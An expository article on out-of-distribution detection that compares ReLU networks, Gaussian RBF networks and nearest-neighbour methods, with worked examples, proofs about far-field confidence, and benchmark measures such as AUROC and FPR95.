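# Radial basis function networks and nearest-neighbour methods for out-of-distribution detection

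## Confidence, distance and the tests used to compare detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source from the model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will also label a photograph of a bird as a cat or a dog, because those are its only labels. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, use this example to illustrate errors caused by unknown data. If the classifier's confidence drops on the bird, a program can withhold the answer and pass the picture to a person, but if the confidence stays high, the mistake can't be detected from the output.

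Radial basis function (RBF) networks and nearest-neighbour methods both work from distances between a new input and stored points, which makes them natural candidates for out-of-distribution detection. An RBF network adds up bell-shaped responses, each centred on one point, that fall towards zero far from the training data. Most image classifiers in this research instead use rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output can grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence falls far from the training data in RBF networks and almost always rises there in ReLU networks. Even so, few researchers have used RBF networks since the 1990s. They have usually been less accurate, and Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution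 Detection*, attribute their decline to the difficulty of training them with more than one layer.

### From class scores to confidence

A classifier for C classes computes C numbers for each input x, the class scores f_1(x), …, f_C(x), and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

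The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It cannot fall below 1/C, the value it takes when all the scores are equal. Three classes with scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and scores of 4, 0 and 0 give 0.96. Scores of 12, 10 and 10 give 0.79 again, since only the differences between scores matter. Confidence therefore moves towards 1 as the gap between the top score and the rest widens, and towards 1/C as the gaps close.

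Softmax probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, so they cannot represent the answer "none of these". Khanna and colleagues instead have their network make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, which allows every class probability to be close to zero at once. The lower bound on the largest class probability is then 0 rather than 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

### ReLU units, Gaussian units and nearest neighbours

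A ReLU unit multiplies the input by a vector of weights w, adds an offset b and replaces negative results with zero:

h(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. A network of these units has piecewise linear class scores, meaning that the input space splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Some regions extend to infinity, and the gaps between scores can keep growing there.

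A Gaussian unit, also called an RBF unit, has a centre z in place of a weight vector, and its output depends only on how far the input lies from that centre:

g(x) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

γ sets how fast the output falls with distance. With γ = 1 the output is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.02 at distance 2 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. An RBF network's class scores are weighted sums of many such units, f_c(x) = Σ_m a_cm exp(−γ‖x − z_m‖²). Far from every centre all the terms are close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax returns about 1/C for each class.

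RBF networks came out of numerical analysis. Lowe (2015) recalls in *Radial Basis Function Networks* that his colleague Broomhead had heard M. J. D. Powell speak on interpolation, the problem of drawing a surface through known points. In *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, Broomhead and Lowe (1988) recast interpolation as a network with one hidden layer. They spread the centres evenly over the region of the data or picked them from the training points, then found the output weights by linear least squares, which has a guaranteed solution.

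The method that later became traditional chooses the centres by clustering. Schwenker, Kestler and Palm, in *Three learning phases for radial-basis-function networks*, trace this step to work by Moody and Darken in 1989. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the training inputs into groups without using their labels, and the mean of each group becomes a centre. The width of each unit then depends on the spread of its group. It might be, for instance, the average distance from the group's members to the centre, multiplied by a factor that the researcher sets by hand. The labels are usually used only in the last step, when a regression fits the output weights. Backpropagation, by contrast, adjusts all the parameters of an ordinary network together to reduce its errors on the labels.

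Lowe stresses that radial basis functions need not be Gaussian, or even local. Schwenker and colleagues list several standard alternatives, including √(r² + σ²), which grows with the distance r to the centre (σ is a width). The loss of confidence far from the centres therefore comes from the Gaussian's decay, and measuring distances to centres is not enough to produce it.

Nearest-neighbour methods skip the fitting altogether and keep the training set. The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) rule finds the k training examples closest to the input and lets them vote:

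v_c(x) = (number of the k nearest examples that belong to class c) / k

If seven of the ten nearest photographs show cats, the vote for "cat" is 0.7. The k-NN distance is the distance from the input to the k-th nearest example, here the tenth. When an input is far from every example, its ten nearest may still all be cats, so the vote is 1.0 even though the k-NN distance is large. For this reason, the usual OOD score is the distance rather than the vote.

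All of this requires a way to measure distance. Images can be compared pixel by pixel or in feature space, the space of vectors that a trained network computes before its output layer. The choice matters because a sample can lie close to others in pixels but far from them in a learned space (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

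### What far-field behaviour means

Let r(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest training input. A classifier's far-field behaviour is how its confidence changes as r(x) grows without limit. A softmax classifier with C classes has low far-field confidence, in the strict sense, if for every ε > 0 there is a radius R such that the confidence is at most 1/C + ε at every input with r(x) ≥ R. Hein and colleagues' result for RBF networks has this form. Their result for ReLU networks applies to one direction at a time. For almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as the number α grows without limit.

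Real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values, can be at most √3072 ≈ 55 apart. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their ReLU theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a classifier's behaviour far from the training data is a good guide to its behaviour on the images it will actually meet.

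Far-field behaviour is also easy to confuse with other good properties of a classifier. Gawlikowski and colleagues list failure on out-of-domain samples, unreliable or overconfident estimates, and sensitivity to adversarial attacks as separate obstacles to using neural networks. The table shows how these properties differ for a classifier of cats and dogs.

| Property | Inputs it concerns | Example of success |
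|---|---|---|
| Low far-field confidence | Points ever farther from all training data | A cat photograph with every pixel value multiplied by a million gets a confidence near 50% |
| Calibration on ordinary test data | New inputs from the training source | Of the new photographs that get 80% confidence, 80% have the right label |
| Resistance to small adversarial changes | Ordinary inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen alterations | A cat photograph keeps the label "cat" after an attacker shifts each pixel imperceptibly |
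| Near-OOD detection | Inputs from another source that closely resemble the training data | Photographs of foxes get lower confidence than photographs of cats and dogs |

A classifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Researchers measure calibration on held-out data from the training source, so two classifiers that give the same outputs on all cats and dogs have the same calibration, whatever they do elsewhere. A ReLU classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be practically 100% confident on a cat image whose pixel values have been multiplied by a million. Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides every class score by one constant. A gap between scores that grows without limit still does so after the division, so Hein and colleagues conclude that rescaling cannot expose the far-away inputs on which ReLU networks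 are overconfident.

Hein and colleagues call adversarial samples "a related but different problem". An adversarially altered image of a cat lies close to the original, so an RBF network proven to have low confidence far from the training data may still classify it as a dog. Conversely, making a classifier resistant to small changes does not prevent high confidence on distant inputs, because it constrains the classifier only near each ordinary image.

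Practitioners probably want near-OOD detection most, but the strict definition above does little to ensure it because it sets no upper limit on R. A Gaussian network whose confidence begins to fall only at a distance of 100 would satisfy the definition. No two 32-by-32 colour images are that far apart, so the network could still give confident labels to foxes, birds and random noise. The widths of the units determine whether confidence falls early enough to be useful. Cutting γ to a quarter doubles the width of every unit but leaves the limit at infinity unchanged.

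The benchmark label "far-OOD" can be misleading in a similar way. Khanna and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They use Tiny ImageNet, a collection of other everyday photographs, as the near-OOD test set and a set of texture images as the far-OOD one. The textures are far from CIFAR-10 in subject matter, but their pixel values are still bounded, and a smooth grey texture can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a given CIFAR-10 photograph than another CIFAR-10 photograph is.

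A classifier that gives each of its C classes probability 1/C on every input has the lowest possible confidence far from the training data. It is also perfectly calibrated if the classes are equally common, and no attacker can change its output. However, it cannot distinguish one class from another, or in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

### How researchers compare detectors

A detector gives each input a score, which is higher for inputs that seem more unusual. Salehi and colleagues' survey lists many such scores. The simplest is the negative of the largest softmax probability, which treats low confidence as a sign of an OOD input. Others, such as the k-NN distance, measure how far an input is from the training data. Researchers compute the score on an in-distribution test set, held out from the training source, and on an OOD test set from a different source. They measure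 how well the scores separate the two sets.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives twenty in-distribution images the scores 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 38, plus one score of 60, and gives five OOD images the scores 21, 37, 50, 80 and 100. The OOD image at 21 outscores 10 of the in-distribution images, the one at 37 outscores 18, the one at 50 outscores 19, and the last two outscore all 20. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87.

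In use, a detector needs a threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) measures the errors at one particular threshold. The usual convention sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass as normal, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass. In the example, a threshold just above 38 passes 19 of the 20 in-distribution images. It also passes two of the five OOD images, those at 21 and 37, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still miss many OOD inputs. Some papers instead require the detector to catch 95% of the OOD images. In the example, that means catching all five, which also flags the ten in-distribution images that score above 21, a false-alarm rate of 50%. FPR95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable.

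Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. A classifier with 99.9% confidence on every cat and dog and 99% on every bird has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though its confidence on birds is badly misleading. Hein and colleagues therefore report the mean maximal confidence, the average confidence over a test set, which reveals this kind of overconfidence.

The same few image collections supply most of the training and test sets:

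- MNIST: 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): small colour images of digits, cropped from photographs of house numbers.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and number in a hundred narrower classes.
- ImageNet: a much larger collection, usually in a version with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

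The same dataset can serve as in-distribution data in one test and OOD data in another. Hein and colleagues trained separate classifiers on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the confidence of each on images from other sources. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the usual near-OOD test and SVHN is a common far-OOD test. CIFAR-100 is normally much harder. Datasets need to be paired with some care because they may share subjects. When Hein and colleagues drew OOD images from ImageNet, they removed the classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, because the classifier would otherwise have been penalised for confidently and correctly labelling an image "cat".

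## Why ReLU networks become more confident far from the data

The proof by Hein and colleagues relies only on the kind of function that a ReLU network computes, so it holds for almost any setting of the weights, regardless of the training data or method. The proof is short, and most of the dispute about it concerns how relevant its conditions are to real inputs.

### From on-off patterns to growing gaps

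A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when its output is zero. Among inputs that switch on exactly the same units, the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers. Its layers therefore collapse into one affine function (a linear function plus a constant) for each class c:

f_c(x) = u_c·x + b_c

The inputs that share an on-off pattern fill a polytope, which is a convex region with flat sides. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The network is still piecewise affine if it includes convolutional layers, residual connections, average or max pooling, or leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

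Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a ray that starts at the origin, which is an all-black image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and passes through x. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never come back to it. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class c is α(u_c·x) + b_c. If k is the class with the largest u_c·x, its lead over another class j is

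α(u_k − u_j)·x + b_k − b_j

This lead grows without limit as α grows. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit of one is 2 higher than that of the other. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. If we ignore the constants b_c and multiply the input by 5, the difference becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%. The scaled input contains no new evidence for the class, since all its values have grown by the same factor.

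Because of the constants, a ReLU classifier can become less confident for a while, and even change its label, as an input moves away from the data. Suppose class A's lead over class B is 0.5α − 2. At α = 1, B is ahead by 1.5 and the confidence is 82%. The two classes tie at α = 4, where confidence is 50%, and by α = 24 class A is ahead by 10. The theorem concerns the limit and puts no upper bound on the α needed to get close to it.

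### Where the theorem does not apply

The result holds for almost every x, rather than all x, because two classes can tie for the largest u_c·x. These ties occur only on a finite number of flat surfaces, which a randomly chosen direction misses with probability 1, but directions close to a tie need a very large α before confidence becomes high. Class scores also vary continuously, so any path between two distant points with different predicted labels crosses a point where the top two classes tie and confidence is at most 50%. A ReLU network therefore has strips of low confidence that run outwards along its decision boundaries, even far from the data.

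Hein and colleagues also assume that no two classes have the same vector u_c within a region. If the two leading classes did, their scores would stay a constant distance apart and neither probability would approach 1. They consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant in that region. The output of a plain feedforward network can be constant throughout an outer region if all the units of one layer are off there. Confidence then stops changing along rays that eventually stay in that region, and the theorem fails only for those rays.

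A more important restriction is that the whole network must be piecewise affine. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, breaks this condition because it rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread separately for each input. Multiplying all the activations going into it by a thousand leaves its output practically unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide networks, an idealisation of very wide ones, trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps its expected output bounded over the whole input space. For the same networks without layer normalisation, there is always some training set that leads to unbounded outputs. In their toy regressions on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, small ReLU networks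 continued in a straight line beyond the data, whereas networks with a layer normalisation soon levelled off.

A network with bounded outputs can still be highly confident far from the data. If the lead of the top class levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 99.995%. The guarantee also depends on training by gradient descent from a random start, because Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data equally well but have unbounded outputs elsewhere.

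### How far inputs have to be scaled

Pixel values are bounded, so it matters how large α has to be. Hein and colleagues generated random images with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and searched for the smallest α, starting from 1, at which a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

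| Training set | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Although the factors are modest, the proof does not cover the projected images in the last column, because projection moves an image off its ray. Scaling a uniform noise image by 8.1 puts about 88% of its values above 1, so the projected image is mostly white with scattered specks. The last column therefore shows only that these networks are very confident on one odd kind of valid image.

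Hein and colleagues also started from smoothed noise images and searched for small changes, of at most 0.3 per pixel value, that would raise the network's confidence. After the search, the average confidence on all four datasets was 100% to three digits. A deliberate search can therefore easily find meaningless inputs that get high confidence, without enlarging them much.

### Why temperature scaling cannot remove the effect

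If temperature scaling divides every class score by T = 2.5, the lead of 10 in the earlier example becomes 4 and the confidence drops from 99.995% to 98.2%. Multiplying the original input by 12.5 instead of 5 brings the lead back to 10. Confidence still rises with distance for any finite T, but if we ignore the constants, an input must be T times as far away to reach the same confidence. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold fails too, because a far enough input will pass any threshold below 100%.

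Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) measured this overconfidence in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* while testing a Bayesian remedy. They multiplied noise images by 2,000 and presented them to networks trained on four standard datasets. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 98.7% on the noise and an AUROC of 0.11. With temperature scaling, these were 98.4% and 0.10. Both AUROCs are far below chance (0.5), so the noise usually got higher confidence than real test photographs. On the other three datasets, AUROC was at most 0.12, with or without temperature scaling.

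With two classes, temperature scaling should not improve the AUROC, because confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by the same T leaves their order unchanged. In the two-class version of CIFAR-10 that Kristiadi and colleagues tested, with noise multiplied by 100, the AUROC was 0.113 both before and after scaling.

### Other uncertainty scores and ensembles

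One might hope to avoid the problem with a different uncertainty score, or by combining several networks. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, examined four scores:

- the largest softmax probability
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely
- the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, which is high when networks are individually confident but disagree

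The last three are meant for several networks at once, which can be an ensemble of separately trained networks or copies of a single network with different units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

Hein and colleagues enlarge the whole input, whereas Ulmer and Cinà enlarge a single feature. This suits hospital records, one of their intended applications, where a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit might be a thousand times too large while the patient's other values are normal. They prove that all four scores converge to fixed values as the feature grows, provided that every class score in every network changes with every feature in the region where the input ends up. They also prove a version of the earlier theorem for a single network. If no two class scores change at the same rate as the feature grows, the probability of one class converges to 1.

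Their condition is easier to violate than that of Hein and colleagues, because a single zero entry in any of the vectors u_c violates it. In a toy problem with two input features, they found at least one zero at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in the same outer region. They leave open whether the proof extends to GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU popular in language models.

An uncertainty score that converges far from the data can still detect distant inputs if it converges to a high enough value. The confidence of an RBF network also converges, to 1/C, which is what we want. For ensembles, the theorem does not determine the limit of the uncertainty score. Suppose that two networks are each almost certain about a distant input. If they favour different classes, the averaged probabilities are 50–50 and both the entropy and the mutual information are as high as they can be, so the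 ensemble detects the input. If they favour the same class, both scores are near zero and the ensemble misses it.

Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection can succeed in theory when the networks are diverse enough, but argue that it is unreliable in practice. On data shaped like two interlocking crescents, they found that dropout and an ordinary ensemble both produced wide, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members. For ensembles, then, the proof shows only that uncertainty is not guaranteed to keep rising with distance, not that they become certain about distant inputs.

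### Why softmax confidence still detects many OOD images

On ordinary image benchmarks, ReLU networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images than on test images from the training distribution, so softmax confidence is of some use as an OOD score. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test set, 80% on SVHN and 76% on CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of about 0.85 on both OOD sets. This is only moderately good, since a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the SVHN images.

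Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out to explain this. They put the usual AUROC of softmax confidence between 0.75 and 0.99, and found that methods designed to improve on it typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Their explanation concerns the feature vector φ(x) that the network computes before its output layer. Apart from a small constant, the score of a class is

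‖w_c‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θ_c

where w_c is the weight vector of the class in the output layer and θ_c is the angle between w_c and φ(x). Halving the length of φ(x) halves all the gaps between scores, just as a temperature of 2 would, but for that one input only.

Training makes the later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely has these features in the usual combination, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point in an unusual direction. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on three kinds of handwritten digit. Six digit images had feature vectors with lengths from 8.1 to 10.0, and the network classified them with 100% confidence. For four Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the lengths ranged from 1.3 to 3.9 and the confidence from 56% to 99%.

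The arrangement of the class vectors w_c also matters. In trained networks they are about equally long and spread roughly evenly in all directions, which leaves large regions between the classes where confidence is low. To test whether this helps, Pearce and colleagues fixed the vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on the three digit classes. Accuracy was at least 99.2% with every arrangement, but the AUROC against Fashion-MNIST was 0.99 with evenly spread vectors and only 0.70 to 0.74 with three uneven arrangements. This is good evidence that the arrangement causes part of the effect, at least in a small network.

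Pearce and colleagues also think that two-dimensional plots have given people the wrong intuition. A network can extract little from two input values, and the most obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example's values. In images, a program can check for pixel values outside the permitted range. The researchers also question whether an over-bright digit should count as OOD at all.

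Their last experiment tries to measure how much extrapolation harms OOD detection. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They compared softmax entropy with a score based on the density of training examples in feature space, which treats inputs in sparse regions as unusual. They attribute the density score's improvement over entropy to softmax extrapolation, in which unfamiliar features land in areas of high confidence away from the training examples. The remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC they attribute to feature collapse, in which OOD images get the same features as training images, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

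| Training set | AUROC of softmax entropy | Loss attributed to extrapolation | Loss attributed to feature collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Pearce and colleagues conclude that feature collapse does more harm than extrapolation. This holds on average and for the three colour datasets, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST extrapolation did several times more harm than feature collapse. The split between the two is also rough. Any weakness in the density estimate counts as feature collapse, which makes extrapolation look less important than it is, but the extrapolation column also includes losses from ambiguous training images, on which a classifier should have low confidence.

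*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a wider range of settings, including text and transformers. On eight datasets, predictions tended to move towards a constant as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. For classifiers, this constant was close to the class frequencies in the training set, which means nearly equal probabilities if the classes are equally common. As in the digit example, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller activations in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets dominated its output. This is consistent with the theorem because enlarging an input eventually enlarges the activations too, and the paper's mathematical analysis excludes that case by limiting inputs to a length of at most 1.

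The theorem is a poor guide to average behaviour on ordinary photographs, and a simple range check removes the inputs it strictly applies to. It is more relevant to measurements without a natural upper limit, where an extreme value may be genuine and a range check can't safely discard it. The benchmark results do not provide the missing guarantee for images either. Pearce and colleagues restrict their claims to OOD images not chosen to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues report that adversarial inputs are an exception to the pattern they found. The CIFAR-10 network that averaged 80% confidence on house numbers averaged 100% on the deliberately altered noise.

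## Which distance-based classifiers lose confidence far from the data

Whether a distance-based classifier loses confidence far from the data depends on how it turns distances into probabilities. RBF networks are guaranteed to lose confidence there, unlike ReLU networks, and Hein and colleagues gave a formula for this guarantee. Some other classifiers built entirely on distances become as overconfident as a linear classifier, and others keep the same confidence however far an input lies from the data.

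### How far is far enough for a Gaussian network

Hein and colleagues consider an RBF network with one Gaussian unit on each of the N training inputs x_1, …, x_N. The score of class c is

f_c(x) = Σ_l a_cl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where a_cl is the weight of unit l for class c, and γ sets how quickly a unit's output falls with distance. Let C be the number of classes and r(x) the distance from x to the nearest training input. The weights enter the theorem through a single number, A. For any two classes c and j, add up the differences |a_cl − a_jl| over all the units. A is the largest total for any pair of classes. If, for some ε > 0,

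r(x)² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Cε))

then the softmax probability of every class lies between 1/C − ε and 1/C + ε. The logarithms are natural.

The proof starts from the fact that every training input is at least r(x) from x. No unit's output therefore exceeds exp(−γr(x)²), and two class scores can differ by at most A exp(−γr(x)²). The condition on r(x) makes this difference at most log(1 + Cε). The probability of class c is 1 / Σ_j exp(f_j − f_c), and each of the C terms in that sum lies between 1/(1 + Cε) and 1 + Cε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Cε)/C = 1/C + ε and at least 1/[C(1 + Cε)] ≥ 1/C − ε.

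The theorem is stated for training with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the proof works for any weights. It also works for centres that are not training inputs, such as cluster means, if r(x) is the distance to the nearest centre. Hein and colleagues describe the result as "at least qualitatively known" but could not find a reference for it.

Suppose there are ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, so every class probability must be within one percentage point of 10%. Then log(1 + Cε) is about 0.095, A divided by this is about 1,049, and the logarithm of that is 6.96. With γ = 1, the required distance is √6.96, or about 2.6. With γ = 0.01, it is about 26. MNIST-sized images have 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two of them can be at most √784 = 28 apart, which happens only when every pixel is black in one and white in the other. The theorem therefore applies to hardly any images when γ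 = 0.01.

The weights matter much less than γ because A appears inside a logarithm, but A is a sum over the whole training set, so it can be large. If each of the 60,000 MNIST training images added 1 to A, the required distance would be 3.7 for γ = 1 and 37 for γ = 0.01. No image can reach a distance of 37. Confidence may well fall sooner than the bound suggests, since the bound treats every training image as if it were as close as the nearest.

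### Five classifiers and two training points

A one-dimensional example is enough to compare the Gaussian network with its alternatives. Class A has a single training point at −1 and class B has one at 1. The test inputs are 1, which is a training point, 3, which is a little way outside the data, and 100. The five methods are:

- a linear classifier with scores −2x for class A and 2x for class B
- a sum of Gaussians with scores 4 exp(−(x + 1)²) and 4 exp(−(x − 1)²)
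- a softmax over negative squared distances, with scores −(x + 1)² and −(x − 1)²
- the 1-NN vote, which gives the class of the nearest training point a probability of 1
- the 1-NN distance, which is the distance to that point

The weights make the first three classifiers about equally confident at the training points.

| Method | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, confidence | 98.2% | 99.9994% | 100% |
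| Sum of Gaussians, confidence | 98.1% | 51.8% | 50% |
| Softmax over negative squared distances, confidence | 98.2% | 99.9994% | 100% |
| 1-NN vote | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1-NN distance | 0 | 2 | 99 |

Only the sum of Gaussians loses confidence far from the data. Here A is 8, so with ε = 0.01 the theorem guarantees a confidence of at most 51% at distances of 2.45 or more from the nearest training point. The confidence already falls to 51% at a distance of about 2.15. At x = 100 the two scores are so close to zero that the classifier can't distinguish the classes.

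The 1-NN distance also reacts to the distant input, but it is not a confidence and does not indicate the class. A program would have to combine it with a classifier, for example by withholding the label when the distance exceeds a threshold. The softmax over squared distances is mathematically equivalent to the linear classifier, so it gives exactly the same confidences.

### Why squared distances can give a linear classifier

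Suppose each class has one representative point c_k, called a prototype, and its score is the negative squared distance to that point. Expanding the square gives

−‖x − c_k‖² = −‖x‖² + 2c_k·x − ‖c_k‖²

The term −‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it has no effect on softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. It is also the only term that is not linear in x, so the remaining score is linear, with weights 2c_k and offset −‖c_k‖². In the example, the distances from 100 to the two training points are 99 and 101, which differ by only 2%, but their squares differ by 400. At any input x, the squares differ by 4x, so the difference grows without limit as x moves away from the training points.

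*Prototypical networks* are a well-known use of this formula. They learn each new class from a few examples by averaging the examples' feature vectors into a prototype. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell and colleagues, 2017) contains the same derivation. The researchers found squared distance effective even though it is equivalent to a linear model, and they suggest that the network learns all the necessary non-linearity in its features. The classifier is linear in those features rather than in the raw input (*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, 2020).

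That distinction doesn't help far from the data if a ReLU network computes the features. A linear function of piecewise linear features is piecewise linear in the input, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks applies to the whole classifier, with the same exceptions for ties. Replacing a ReLU network's output layer with a softmax over squared distances to fixed prototypes therefore does not stop it from being overconfident far from the data.

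The result looks less strange in terms of probability. *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022) notes that the softmax over squared distances follows from modelling each class as a Gaussian distribution. At x = 100, the density of class B is proportional to e^−9801 and that of class A to e^−10201. Both are practically zero, but B's is e^400 times as large. If the classes had these distributions and the input certainly came from one of them, near-certainty about B would be correct. But OOD detection has to determine whether the input came from either class at all. The sum of the two densities is relevant to that, but Bayes' rule divides by it, so the resulting class probabilities don't show how small it is.

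The RBF network in the theorem loses confidence far from the data because it passes the Gaussian values themselves to softmax, where a probabilistic model would pass their logarithms. When two Gaussian values are both close to zero, their difference is also close to zero, but the difference between their logarithms can be very large. Bayesian inference about the two classes would therefore not produce the same loss of confidence.

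Normalised RBF networks divide each unit's output by the sum of all the units' outputs, so the shares always add up to 1. If each class has one unit, all units have the same width and the shares are treated as class probabilities, this is exactly a softmax over −γ times the squared distances. *Normalized Gaussian Radial Basis Function networks* (1998) reports that normalised networks generalise very well but lose the localised character of standard RBF networks. In effect, each unit dominates a region of the input space, including all the empty space on its side of the data.

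*On normalising radial basis function networks* (Shorten and Murray-Smith, 1994) describes how normalisation can also change the shape of a unit's response and make the response reappear far from the unit's centre. This happens easily when widths differ. For example, if class A's unit at −1 has γ = 0.25 and class B's unit at 1 has γ = 1, class B's share is 73% at x = 1 and 50% at x = 3. By x = 5, class A has 99.9%, even though its only training point is farther away than B's.

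Using plain distances instead of squared ones stops confidence from growing far from the data, but doesn't make the classifier uncertain there. The distances from any input above 1 to the two training points differ by exactly 2, so a softmax over negative distances gives the same 88% confidence at 1, 3 and 100. In general, the difference between the distances to two prototypes is at most the distance between them, and confidence levels off along each ray, usually above 1/C.

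### Nearest-neighbour votes and distances

The k-NN vote levels off too. Consider inputs αu, where u is a direction of length 1 and α grows. The squared distance from αu to training input x_i is

α² − 2α u·x_i + ‖x_i‖²

The α² term is the same for every training input, so for large α the nearest examples are those with the largest u·x_i, meaning those farthest out in direction u. With a finite training set, the order of the neighbours and the vote eventually stop changing. For example, if the k outermost examples in that direction all show cats, the vote for "cat" stays unanimous as α grows, and if they are six cats and four dogs, it stays at 0.6.

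The vote far from the data depends on k. In the two-point example, the 1-NN vote is always unanimous and the 2-NN vote is always evenly split, even at the training points. When k equals the size of the training set, the vote equals the class frequencies. None of these values changes as an input moves farther from the data. In *The Compact Support Neural Network*, Barbu and Mou (2021) object on related grounds to an OOD score based on a modified k-NN classifier, writing that k-NN "does not have a concept of 'too far'". This is a fair description of the vote, but the k-NN distance does grow as an input moves away from the data.

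Let M be the largest norm (distance from the origin) of any training input. By the triangle inequality, every training input is at least ‖x‖ − M away from x, so the k-NN distance is at least that large. In the example, M = 1, and the distance at x = 100 is exactly 100 − 1 = 99. The k-NN distance therefore grows without limit in every direction, with no exceptions for ties and no conditions on weights or widths. A detector that rejects every input whose k-NN distance exceeds a fixed threshold accepts only inputs in a bounded region around the data.

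This guarantee holds only in the space where the detector measures distance. Many detectors measure it between network features, and for them the guarantee applies to inputs far from the training data only if the features of those inputs are also far from the training features.

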